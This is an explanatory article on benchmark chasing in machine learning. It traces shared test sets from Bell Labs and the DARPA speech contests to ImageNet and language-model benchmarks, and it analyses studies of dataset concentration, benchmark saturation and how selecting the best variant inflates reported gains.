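# Benchmark chasing in machine learning and the narrowing of research

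## Benchmarks, leaderboards and what counts as chasing them

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers judge most new methods by benchmarks, which are shared tests made up of a task, a dataset that represents the task, and a metric that scores performance as a number. Benchmarks let separate research groups compare their methods, and many well-known advances, from speech recognition to protein structure prediction, came out of benchmark contests.

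Critics say the same contests narrowed the field. They argue that researchers who compete for the best score crowd onto a few datasets, settle for small gains and give up on unconventional methods that do not win immediately. They object to benchmark chasing, in which researchers choose projects for the chance of beating the best published score rather than for what they would learn from them. The issue now also involves research agents, AI systems that propose, run and evaluate experiments with little human help, because developers usually set them to raise a measurable score.

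### The parts of a benchmark

In February 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored seven computer systems on spoken requests about travel planning. Kubala, Barry and colleagues (1992), of the Massachusetts firm BBN, reported these results for their own entry:

| Task | Test data | Metric | BBN's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the words | 687 evaluable utterances | Word error rate | 6.2% |
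| Transcribe the words | All 971 utterances | Word error rate | 9.4% |
| Respond to the request | 687 evaluable utterances | Weighted error score | 43.7 (lowest of seven systems) |

The task is a precise specification of what the system must do. The dataset is a few hundred recordings that represent everything travelers might ask. Word error rate, the usual metric for speech, is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so lower is better. A score always applies to a particular dataset. The first two rows describe the same system at the same task, but the error rate in the second is one and a half times as high because it counts 284 more utterances.

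The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best published score on a benchmark. A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their scores. *DataPerf* (2022), a project that builds benchmarks for dataset creation, reserves the term "challenge" for a public contest to top a leaderboard within a fixed time. In a typical research paper, the results table lists rival methods in rows, and the authors put their own score in bold if it beats the rest.

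The recordings in such a test form a held-out test set: data that the builders may not use for training. Without that rule a program could score perfectly by memorizing the answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what a held-out score can establish. Take a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and let ℓ be the penalty for a wrong answer. The score is the average penalty:

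R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Researchers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over all data of the same kind that the model could meet. The average error on the test set is a good estimate of it if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Under those conditions, we should expect about 13 mistakes in 10,000 new digits of the same kind. Extending the result to smudged digits on envelopes, or to reading in general, requires further assumptions.

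### How the practice began

Shared test data are older than the contests that made them the norm. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace them to Bell Labs around 1960. Two researchers there, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write the alphabet and the ten digits, then transferred the 1,800 characters to punch cards. When they tested a published recognition method on the cards, it got 19.6% right, while its inventors had reported 78.4% on their own data. One of those inventors, Bledsoe, later trained the method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, probably the first documented split between training and test data. Highleyman mailed copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage, and warned that a proper standard should be more complete than his.

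A funder turned this habit into a rule. From the 1960s into the 1980s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave a few elite AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, describes program managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked at review meetings. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of research on language, remember the grants as "patient money". The results fell far short of the promises. In 1969, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had already compared speech recognition to schemes for turning water into gasoline. By the late 1980s, funding had dried up across AI. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017) argues that in the US in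 the mid-1980s, only a program that put evaluation first could have won money for speech and language.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed awarding funding through a contest. DARPA would set the task, and every entrant would transcribe recordings its system had never processed. The builders of the most accurate system would win the grant, and all entrants would have to share their methods. According to Koch and Peterson, Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organized the first contest in 1987. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives part of the credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM. One speech researcher complained that the arrangement was like being in first grade again. It became known as the Common Task Framework, and informally as benchmarking or, less kindly, "bake-offs".

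The two entrants in 1987 took opposite approaches to speech. Carnegie Mellon University's engineers relied on expert knowledge. Their paper in DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, describes a pronunciation dictionary built on more than 150 rules, one of which allows the *i* in "Columbia" to be either a full vowel or a *y*. BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as the output of a chain of unseen states, with probabilities derived from recordings. One of BBN's scientists recalled that theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly in 1987 and decisively a year later, when five more teams competed. Koch and Peterson take the two results as proof that a crude number could settle a dispute that years of argument had left open.

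The first round was a less direct comparison than this suggests. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* documents the tests for the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. In March 1987 BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, after its engineers had fitted the system to their voices. A month later Carnegie Mellon reported results on 100 other sentences from ten speakers whose voices were new to its system, which is the harder problem. Both also ran 90 sentences from three live speakers. The organizers did not choose a single set of 300 sentences for every system until June 1988. A narrow win under the 1987 conditions is weak evidence for the statistical approach, so the case for it depends on the 1988 results.

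Pallett also describes how the organizers learned by trial and error how to make a test fair. In the October 1987 test they reused ten sentences for each of four speakers on which BBN's system had made errors in March, which biased the scores downward. In 1988 researchers noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in another part of the speech collection, so they agreed on a standard set of 72 training speakers that excluded those eight. The organizers held back more recordings for later rounds.

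TIMIT, another DARPA collection of speech recordings, appeared in December 1988 with separate training and test parts, as *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) notes. The method also spread to neighboring fields. DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual evaluation of search systems, in 1992. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) says the method was also used for face recognition and other biometrics, and notes that some DARPA challenges let entrants keep their methods secret, which dropped half of the original arrangement. Laboratories began to score their own systems every hour on data that they had set aside. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) credits the accumulated small improvements with much of today's dictation, automatic translation and optical character recognition. Biologists have run CASP, a contest in predicting the structure of proteins, since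 1994, and in 2024 two researchers won a Nobel Prize for a system that had far outperformed every earlier method there.

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language papers in the early 1990s but had become standard ten years later. Church, who had helped bring this about, thought he and his allies might have succeeded too well: "now there is no longer much room for anything else."

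### Organic and formal evaluation

Koch and Peterson explain the change as a switch between two ways of judging progress. In what they call organic evaluation, a few reviewers accept a paper, and over the following years other researchers build on its claims or ignore them. No central body decides, and researchers weigh novelty, robustness, cost, significance and much else without a common scale. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one value, or very few, standardizes the measurement and gets an answer at once, as in clinical trials. Most sciences use both, with organic evaluation mainly for basic research and formal evaluation for applications. AI research was unusual in relying on formal evaluation across nearly the whole field.

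Organic evaluation is slow and does not show funders whether their money produced anything. It can also fail badly, as it did in early AI, when the field split into schools around a few strong personalities and had no agreed way to find out who was right. Formal evaluation can settle such disputes, but whoever picks the metric also sets the research agenda. Researchers who lived through the shift to formal evaluation still disagree about it. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* contrasts earlier DARPA grants for crazy ideas that might be a breakthrough with the demand for metrics under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001. Others say the field needed measurement to get away from elegant techniques that did not work.

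According to Koch and Peterson, machine learning researchers in the 1990s and 2000s already put accuracy first, but reviewers and theorists still gave weight to efficiency, simplicity and explanation, and several families of methods flourished side by side. Benchmarks alone therefore cannot explain any narrowing that came later. The obvious candidate for what else changed is the rise of deep learning, the use of large neural networks, after the ImageNet image-recognition contest of 2012.

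### What counts as chasing

Whether research counts as benchmark chasing depends on why someone chose to do it. Some critics prefer the term SOTA-chasing, which they apply to papers that report a state-of-the-art number but contribute little of lasting value. Defining chasing by motive instead of by the finished paper also covers work that happened to produce something useful. It fits the concern about narrowing better too, because a field narrows through what its members decide to work on. However, there is little direct evidence of motives. Most of the available evidence is about the expected results of chasing: which datasets people use, how large the gains are, and which methods survive.

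Benchmark chasing is easy to confuse with other problems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists narrow research objectives, gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world as separate complaints, and fixing one may not help with another.

Overfitting to a benchmark, or fitting the test set, happens when researchers score method after method on the same held-out data and keep whichever does best. The chosen method may suit those particular items, in which case its score overstates how well it will do on new ones. Reusing test data this way breaks the condition that it be independent of the model, so statisticians wanted test sets kept locked away. Machine learning researchers published theirs online, yet the benchmarks still worked. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* sets out to explain why.

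Gaming a leaderboard means exploiting the way the ranking works, for example by training on the test items, or by submitting dozens of variants and publicizing only the one that happened to score highest. A company can do this to sell a product without letting the benchmark steer any of its research, so gaming doesn't require chasing. People who follow every rule can still chase a benchmark.

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring what it did once people make it their target. The Netflix Prize, which Orr and Kang describe in detail, is a good example. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It kept part of the test data private so that entrants could not tailor their models to it. A team reached the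 mark in 2009, and there is no reason to doubt the score. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. Netflix had also moved into streaming, where it could observe what people watched and had less need to predict their ratings. The timing of that move was bad luck, but the complexity of the winning system was an example of Goodhart's law. Because the prize rewarded only accuracy, teams improved it by adding complexity that no one wanted to maintain.

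Suppose organizers fixed all of these faults, so that a benchmark draws fresh test items every year, nobody cheats, and the metric captures exactly what users want. A hundred groups each look for the project most likely to beat the top score before the next conference deadline. According to Koch and Peterson, they will probably start from the current best method and change it slightly, because that is the easiest safe way to set a record. If all hundred groups do so, every score on the leaderboard is accurate, but the field has spent a year on one method. The conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka lay down guarantee that a score predicts performance on new data, but they don't cover what the groups would otherwise have tried.

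Research questions can disappear in the same way. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. These curves could show that a method learned well from little data, even if its final accuracy wasn't the highest. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced them, so researchers can lose their reason to work on learning from little data even when everything in the tables is correct.

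Under this definition, the 1987 speech contest was fairly clearly not chasing, even though it was a competition for a score with a grant at stake. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, BBN had backed them while theorists scorned them, and the contest had no earlier record to beat. Either outcome would have taught the field something about rules and statistics. The teams that adopted statistical models after 1988 are harder to classify. Some had learned which approach worked and others may have followed the funding, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

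A paper might gain 0.1 point by tuning, which means adjusting an existing method's settings until the score rises. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is ten more images classified correctly. The paper counts as chasing if nobody would want to read it with a score slightly below the record, which is usually the case. But if the authors show that careful tuning makes an old, neglected method perform as well as the fashionable ones, it isn't chasing, because readers learn that the fashionable methods were ahead because of their settings.

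Researchers who publish a new method that scores below the best result on a benchmark are using the benchmark without chasing its record. Such papers are hard to get accepted. Koch and Peterson report that state-of-the-art results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as the necessary (though not sufficient) condition for acceptance at the major venues. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase they take from Hardt. Under this rule, a new algorithm largely has to outperform the state of the art to justify itself. Researchers who expect reviewers to apply it may never begin work on such a method. Much of the harm from chasing would then consist of papers that nobody wrote, which are hard to count.

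### The charges, and two meanings of narrowing

The claim that benchmark chasing narrowed machine learning breaks down into separate charges, and any of them could hold while the others fail:

1. Researchers concentrate on a few datasets, so that the field learns a great deal about those tests and little about the problems beyond them.
2. Competition for the record pays for small gains, many of which teach nothing and some of which may not be real.
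3. The same competition drives out unconventional methods, including some that would have overtaken the leaders if people had kept working on them.

Narrowing means a fall in the variety of datasets, questions or methods that a field works on, either in share or in absolute amount. For example, a field might publish 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them on a minority method, and ten years later publish 10,000 a year, still with 100 on that method. The method's share has dropped from 10% to 1%, but the amount of work on it is the same. If the count had dropped to ten, the amount would have fallen too.

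The best-known historical evidence of narrowing comes from Koch and Peterson, who estimated publication rates for five approaches to AI from 90,000 papers that appeared at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Deep learning papers multiplied from 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson write that those approaches "effectively faded away", and explain in a note that a constant level in a field growing exponentially is an effective decrease in relevance. Their figures therefore show the other approaches losing share, with little or no decline in the absolute amount of work on them.

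A line of research needs enough people to maintain its tools and train students, so its survival depends on the absolute number of researchers. Their share of the field matters more for whether a minority method gets a fair trial against the leading one, since rival methods compete for the same students, reviewers and computing budgets. But a falling share doesn't hurt the older method if the newcomers came for deep learning and would never have worked on anything else.

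## Concentration on a few datasets

The charge that researchers concentrate on a few datasets is the easiest of the three to check, because researchers name the data they use in their papers. The complaint is older than deep learning. In 1987 the University of California, Irvine (UCI) set up an archive of test data for machine learning researchers. Five years later Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, objected that people measured accuracy on "the standard Irvine data sets" with no regard for any larger task.

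Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Of these, 148 reported experiments, 55 used data from the UCI archive, and 34 used only UCI data or synthetic data, which researchers generate themselves. One paper interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Two of the archive's most popular datasets describe irises and mushrooms, and Wagstaff saw no sign that work on them had affected botany or mycology. She also repeated Langley's point that the archive had drawn effort toward predicting categories and numbers and away from other learning problems.

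Her argument is stronger than her counts support. Of the 148 papers with experiments, 93 used no UCI data, and counts from one conference in one year can't show whether the use of UCI data was growing.

### The 2021 count

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured the trend across the whole field using Papers With Code, a website on which Facebook AI Research linked papers to tasks, datasets and scores. Anyone could add a task or a result, and the site's software then searched for other papers that used the same dataset. In June 2021 the site listed 4,384 datasets and linked them to 60,647 papers.

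The software often recorded a dataset as used when a paper had merely mentioned its name several times, so Koch and colleagues dropped every case in which the paper and the dataset shared no task. They also dropped datasets that only their creators had used. Some of the most popular datasets, including ImageNet, had no task label, so two of the researchers labeled the 90 most used of these by hand. To avoid counting the same work twice, the team left out subtasks and counted only top-level tasks, such as image generation. They then kept only the tasks with more than 34 papers, which were the larger half. That left 133 task communities, with 26,691 papers that used 2,063 datasets a total of 49,008 times.

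For each community they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Suppose a community uses n datasets, and xᵢ is the number of times its papers use dataset i. With x̄ as the average number of uses per dataset,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The numerator adds up the gaps between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. If a community used five datasets 40, 5, 3, 1 and 1 times, the gaps between the ten pairs would add up to 164, so the numerator would be 328. The average would be 10 uses, so the denominator would be 2 × 25 × 10 = 500, and G would be 0.66.

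This formula understates inequality when there are few datasets. Even if one dataset out of five got all the use, G would reach only 0.8. Koch and colleagues therefore multiplied G by n/(n − 1), which is 1.25 here and raises the result to 0.82. They also left out any community in any year in which it had fewer than ten papers. The following invented communities each used five datasets a total of 50 times:

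| Uses of each dataset | G | Corrected G |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 23, 13, 7, 4, 3 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 28, 12, 4, 4, 2 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 40, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

In 2020 the median community had a corrected Gini of 0.60. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite World Bank income Ginis ranging from about 0.25 in Slovenia to 0.63 in South Africa.

A rise over time could have dull causes. Communities grow, and young tasks may start out with only one or two datasets. Koch and colleagues fitted a beta regression, a method suited to outcomes between 0 and 1, in which the Gini for each community and year depends on

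year + size + age + field + (year × size) + (year × field) + a separate baseline for each task

"Field" marks whether the task belongs to computer vision, language or general methodology, and the products let the trend differ by size and field. With size and age held at their averages, the model predicts a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. That is about the same as the rise from 0.49 to 0.60 in the invented table, where the most-used dataset's share of use grows from 46% to 56%. This is a meaningful change over five years, but it is far from all use moving to one dataset.

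The estimate is reasonably robust. The year term has a p-value of 0.02. An alternative measure based on entropy shows the same trend, and so does the larger set of all 269 top-level tasks, except among the smallest tasks. The result for language is less robust. In the main model, the ratio G/(1 − G) grows by about 10% a year in the field at large but by only about 1% a year in language tasks, which is close to no trend. In other versions of the model, concentration in language tasks either rises slightly or falls. With all 269 tasks included, the difference between language and the rest is no longer statistically significant.

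Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, found similar unevenness in a later copy of the same website. Only 51% of the 3,765 vision and language benchmarks they examined had results from three or more different dates, so about half got little use after they appeared. The top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets drew as many papers as all the others in their field combined.

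Some of that gap exists because older datasets have had more years to collect papers. Among datasets whose first results date from 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision had as many papers as the rest combined. That is still very uneven, but much less so than across all years.

### Borrowed data and a few institutions

Koch and colleagues also asked where each community got its datasets. They calculated how much of its use went to datasets that researchers had created for some other task, and what share of its distinct datasets were its own. The medians were:

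| Task communities | Use that went to borrowed datasets | Distinct datasets created for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

The typical community therefore made most of its own datasets but did most of its work on datasets from other communities. Image generation is an extreme case. Only 7.49% of image generation papers on the site evaluated their methods on data meant for that task, and just one of the field's most popular datasets, a collection of faces called FFHQ, was built for it.

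It is less clear whether borrowing narrows research. If ten communities all use ImageNet, the field as a whole works with fewer kinds of pictures than if each had its own collection. But when a method works on ImageNet in one community, the other nine can easily try it, and Koch and colleagues say that such sharing has been central to progress in methods. Their data also don't distinguish between researchers who import a dataset unchanged and those who add new labels to fit it to a new task. Koch and colleagues had too little data to tell whether borrowing was becoming more common.

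Their most quoted finding is that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses, with each dataset credited to its last author's institution. Under a looser definition of a use, the number fell to nine, headed by Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft. In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch explained that about 400 institutions had created datasets, and that the leading ones owed their position mostly to one or two datasets each. The concentration among institutions therefore largely reflects the concentration on a few datasets.

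Concentration on a few datasets also raises the question of who sets the research agenda. Face recognition papers relied mainly on eight datasets. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of them, which together accounted for about a third of use. These funders had reasons to want face recognition that a university or a civil liberties group might not share. Koch and colleagues say they did not test whether funders' interests steered research.

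### Why researchers choose the same datasets

Researchers concentrate on a few datasets partly because of cost. In the AIhub interview, Koch says that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars, and that few organizations have the raw material for some tasks, such as driving records from autonomous cars. Researchers may also use a famous dataset even when they know of one that fits the problem better, because a result on an unknown dataset looks less legitimate to reviewers. This second reason is close to benchmark chasing, but usage counts can't separate its effect from that of cost.

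*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* suggests that the most popular datasets attract so many researchers because they are presented as tests of a general ability. A good score on FERET, a face recognition program on which the US government spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998, mattered to face recognition researchers. ImageNet's creators, by contrast, described it as the most comprehensive coverage of "the image world", and one of them, Fei-Fei Li, called large-scale object recognition the north star of computer vision. Success on ImageNet counted as progress in vision as a whole, so researchers in many subfields had a reason to compete on it. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of language tests, attracted language researchers in the same way.

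The contents of these datasets were much more accidental than their names suggest. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words compiled for another purpose. In ImageNet's 2011 version, 45% of the images whose country of origin researchers could identify came from the US, and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, got 30 proposals, and cut the list to about nine, partly by dropping tasks with licensing problems or awkward formats. When a field concentrates on such datasets, these choices also shape what it studies, so years of research on "vision" can be limited to the objects that WordNet lists and that Americans tend to photograph.

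The argument rests on two famous successes, without any comparison to datasets that claimed to be general and failed to catch on. Ott and colleagues did make a comparison, though a small one. Among datasets with first results in 2018, they took 20 of the most used and 20 of the least used:

| | Most used | Least used |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task served (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Separate tests within the dataset (median) | 2 | 1 |
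| Had its own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Began as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

Breadth, leaderboards and prestige were all associated with a dataset's popularity, but starting out in a competition was not. Broader datasets may be more popular because researchers prefer tests that look general. A simpler explanation is that a dataset useful for two tasks draws papers from two communities. Popularity may also have produced some of the breadth, because the count of tasks includes ones that the creators didn't foresee. The comparison covers 40 datasets and doesn't try to separate these factors, so it can't show which explanation is right.

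### Whether concentration amounts to narrowing

Koch told AIhub that the study showed the conditions for distorted progress, wasted money and ethical damage were present, but could not show whether any of these harms was happening.

Some concentration is necessary, because researchers can compare models directly only if they test them on the same benchmarks. Such comparisons are difficult in research on satellite images, where papers use many different benchmarks. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers on models that learn from large collections of these images and that others can then adapt to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. The papers used 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations, and 50 of the 143 papers they could check used none of the top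 ten. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

As a result, readers can't tell which model is best. Even when two papers reported the same model on the same test, using what looked like the same procedure, their scores differed by at least five points in 47 of 252 cases. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. A field with this problem would benefit from concentrating on fewer datasets, but its papers would also need to run each test the same way.

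Their study also shows that the Gini coefficient can mislead when communities have different numbers of datasets. Corley and colleagues calculated a coefficient of 0.51 for their 401 benchmarks, not far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues report for the median community in 2020. Yet no benchmark comes close to dominating research on satellite images. With hundreds of benchmarks, a coefficient of 0.51 can mean that many appear once or twice and a few appear somewhat more often. In a community with five datasets, it would mean that the most popular one got nearly half of all use.

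The coefficient can rise even when a community uses more datasets. Suppose a community uses five datasets ten times each, so that its Gini is 0. If researchers then release five new datasets and each is used once, the community uses twice as many datasets as before, but its corrected Gini rises to 0.45. Koch's statement to AIhub that communities were using "fewer and fewer" datasets therefore went beyond what the coefficient can establish, because it measures how unevenly researchers spread their work over the datasets they use, not how many they use.

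Something like the invented case probably happened. New datasets kept appearing, and in the typical community most datasets were homegrown but got less use than the borrowed ones. Ott and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks with any new results began to climb in 2013 and was highest in 2020, at 432 in language and 1,100 in vision. None of the language tasks they tracked stopped producing new records altogether once it was established. The number of datasets in use was therefore growing in the same years that Koch and colleagues found a few datasets taking a larger share of total use.

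Both studies depend on a website that volunteers filled in, and its coverage was uneven. Koch and colleagues looked for 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 58.9% of them on the site. Those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly rarely cited. In a stricter check, Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited any of 20 datasets, found 14 with record scores that the site lacked or might have lacked, and estimated that it held about a third of all record-setting results. Because that estimate rests on only 14 papers, sampling error alone would allow anything from about a fifth to more than half.

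The site's incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for the trend in concentration than for its level. The site had 38.9% of the conference papers from 2015 and 68.8% of those from 2020. If volunteers entered the famous datasets first and the obscure ones later, the recorded Gini would have risen even if researchers had changed nothing. Koch and colleagues partly guard against this by controlling for the size of each community, and in a separate analysis of the whole site they found that its growth had no significant effect. But neither check measures how many uses of minor datasets went unrecorded in the papers the site covered.

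Dataset usage counts can't show directly what the field neglected. Ott and colleagues describe an earlier study in which they compared the available medical benchmarks with what doctors and other clinical staff wanted AI to do. The staff most urgently wanted help with documentation and administrative work, but no benchmarks existed for those tasks. This gap in what researchers study would remain even if they spread their work evenly across the existing datasets. The comparison also doesn't show that competition for scores caused the gap, since patient records are hard to obtain and researchers might have neglected paperwork anyway.

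### Language models and the turnover of tests

Koch and colleagues' data end in 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT reorganized the field. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract topics and datasets from more than 100,000 papers at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of papers using ImageNet, long the most widely used image dataset, peaked in 2022. From 2023, the use of three language model tests rose sharply: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K and MATH (both math problems).

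Researchers were also creating many more benchmarks. The share of papers that present one grew from 10.07% in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025, although the count for 2025 is incomplete. The number of available datasets was growing quickly, but the range of subjects may not have been, because nearly all of the ten most common themes among these papers concerned large language models. Xue and colleagues do not report how unevenly researchers used the new benchmarks, so their figures can't be used to extend the Gini trend.

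Tests of language models also wear out fast. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer rank them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set out to measure this for 60 text benchmarks. They took the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, divided it by the standard error of the difference, SE, and converted the ratio R to an index between 0 and 1:

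R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE  S = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high or very high when the index is 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how they estimated the noise. Suppose the best model gets 92% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 90%. By the usual formula, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, R is about 4.9, and the index is practically zero, so the test still separates the models easily. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, here 100, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results. The standard error then becomes 4 points, R drops to about 0.5, and the index rises to 0.78, which puts the test in the "high" category. When they reran the analysis with the full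 number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. Their ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Newer benchmarks were only somewhat less likely to be saturated than older ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, reports that 54.5% of the benchmarks in that study that were more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private did not noticeably reduce saturation either, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

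Two prominent benchmarks stopped being useful in 2026. In February, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, saying it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, was saturated about 14 months after its launch.

These short lifespans weaken one part of the criticism. ImageNet could shape a decade of work because it stayed useful for that long, while a test that lasts 14 months gives researchers much less time to build habits around it. Companies also don't seem to rely on a tiny set of tests. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. But a count of datasets can overstate variety, because a new test may serve the same goal as the old one, as when a harder set of math problems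 replaces an easier set.

Nobody appears to have repeated Koch and colleagues' field-wide calculation for the years after 2020. More recent counts cover small subfields and measure different things. Corley and colleagues found no steady rise in the Gini coefficient for satellite-image benchmarks after 2023. *LAND* (2026) reports high inequality among neuromorphic datasets, which are used to study computing modeled on the nervous system, but it counts how often papers that introduce datasets cite one another rather than how often researchers use the data.

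A new count would also be harder to make, because Meta shut down the source, Papers With Code, in July 2025. The old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page that promotes a would-be successor. The leaderboards are gone, though a frozen archive of the data remains public. *Reviving Papers with Code*, by Hugging Face staff member nielz_r, describes an attempt to rebuild the site with AI agents that read papers and generate leaderboards. So far he has included only high-impact papers that he already knew to be state of the art. This selection would badly skew a measure of concentration, because it leaves out the little-used datasets.

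## Small gains and whether they are real

The criticism that competition rewards small gains combines three claims: most gains are small, many of the small ones are illusory, and even the real ones teach researchers little. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a gain of 0.2 points can be real and instructive, and a gain of ten points can come from an unfair comparison.

Nobody seems to have measured the size of gains across the whole field, but specialists describe small gains in their own areas. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) that new methods in metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two images are, often beat earlier ones by only a few points. In machine translation, the usual metric is BLEU, which measures how closely a system's wording matches a human translation. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues,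 2021) reports that the best two systems on one translation dataset were 0.14 BLEU points apart. But settings that papers often leave out, such as whether the scoring program ignores capital letters, can shift a score by as much as 1.8 points. Unless both teams used the same settings, a lead of 0.14 is no evidence about which system translates better.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

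Chance can produce a small gain even when everyone uses the same settings. Suppose a model would get 90% of all images of some kind right. Its score on a particular test set depends partly on which images happen to be in the set. For n images and a true accuracy p, the typical size of this random error, called the standard error, is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003

or 0.3 point on a test set of 10,000 images.

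Now suppose a team trains 20 variants of the model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and publishes the best score. If the variants make their errors independently, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above 90%, or 0.56 point. Each measurement was honest and the team improved nothing, but the paper reports a gain. The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as the test set gets larger:

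| Equally good variants | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items | 100,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 points | 0.17 points | 0.05 points |
| 20 | 1.77 points | 0.56 points | 0.18 points |
| 100 | 2.38 points | 0.75 points | 0.24 points |

In practice teams score all their variants on the same images, which makes the effect smaller. Almost every variant fails on a blurred or mislabeled image, so a test set with many such images lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which variant wins. The winner depends only on images that some variants get right and others get wrong. Let d be the share of images on which exactly one of two equally accurate variants is right, and suppose it is the same for every pair. The expected inflation for the best of 20 is then about

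1.87 × √(d/2n)

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the share of test examples that exactly one of them gets right, d, is 18%, and the inflation is 0.56 point, as before. If d is only 4%, the inflation drops to 0.26 point. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers of the time were very similar, and that this similarity lets researchers reuse a test set for longer.

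A real difference between two models is also easier to detect when they make similar errors. The standard error of the gap in accuracy is about √(d/n), where d is the share of images that only one of the models gets right and n is the number of test images. A 0.5-point lead is therefore only 1.2 standard errors if the models' errors are independent, but 2.5 if d is 4%. A table of accuracies doesn't show which images each model got wrong, so readers can't use it to tell which case applies.

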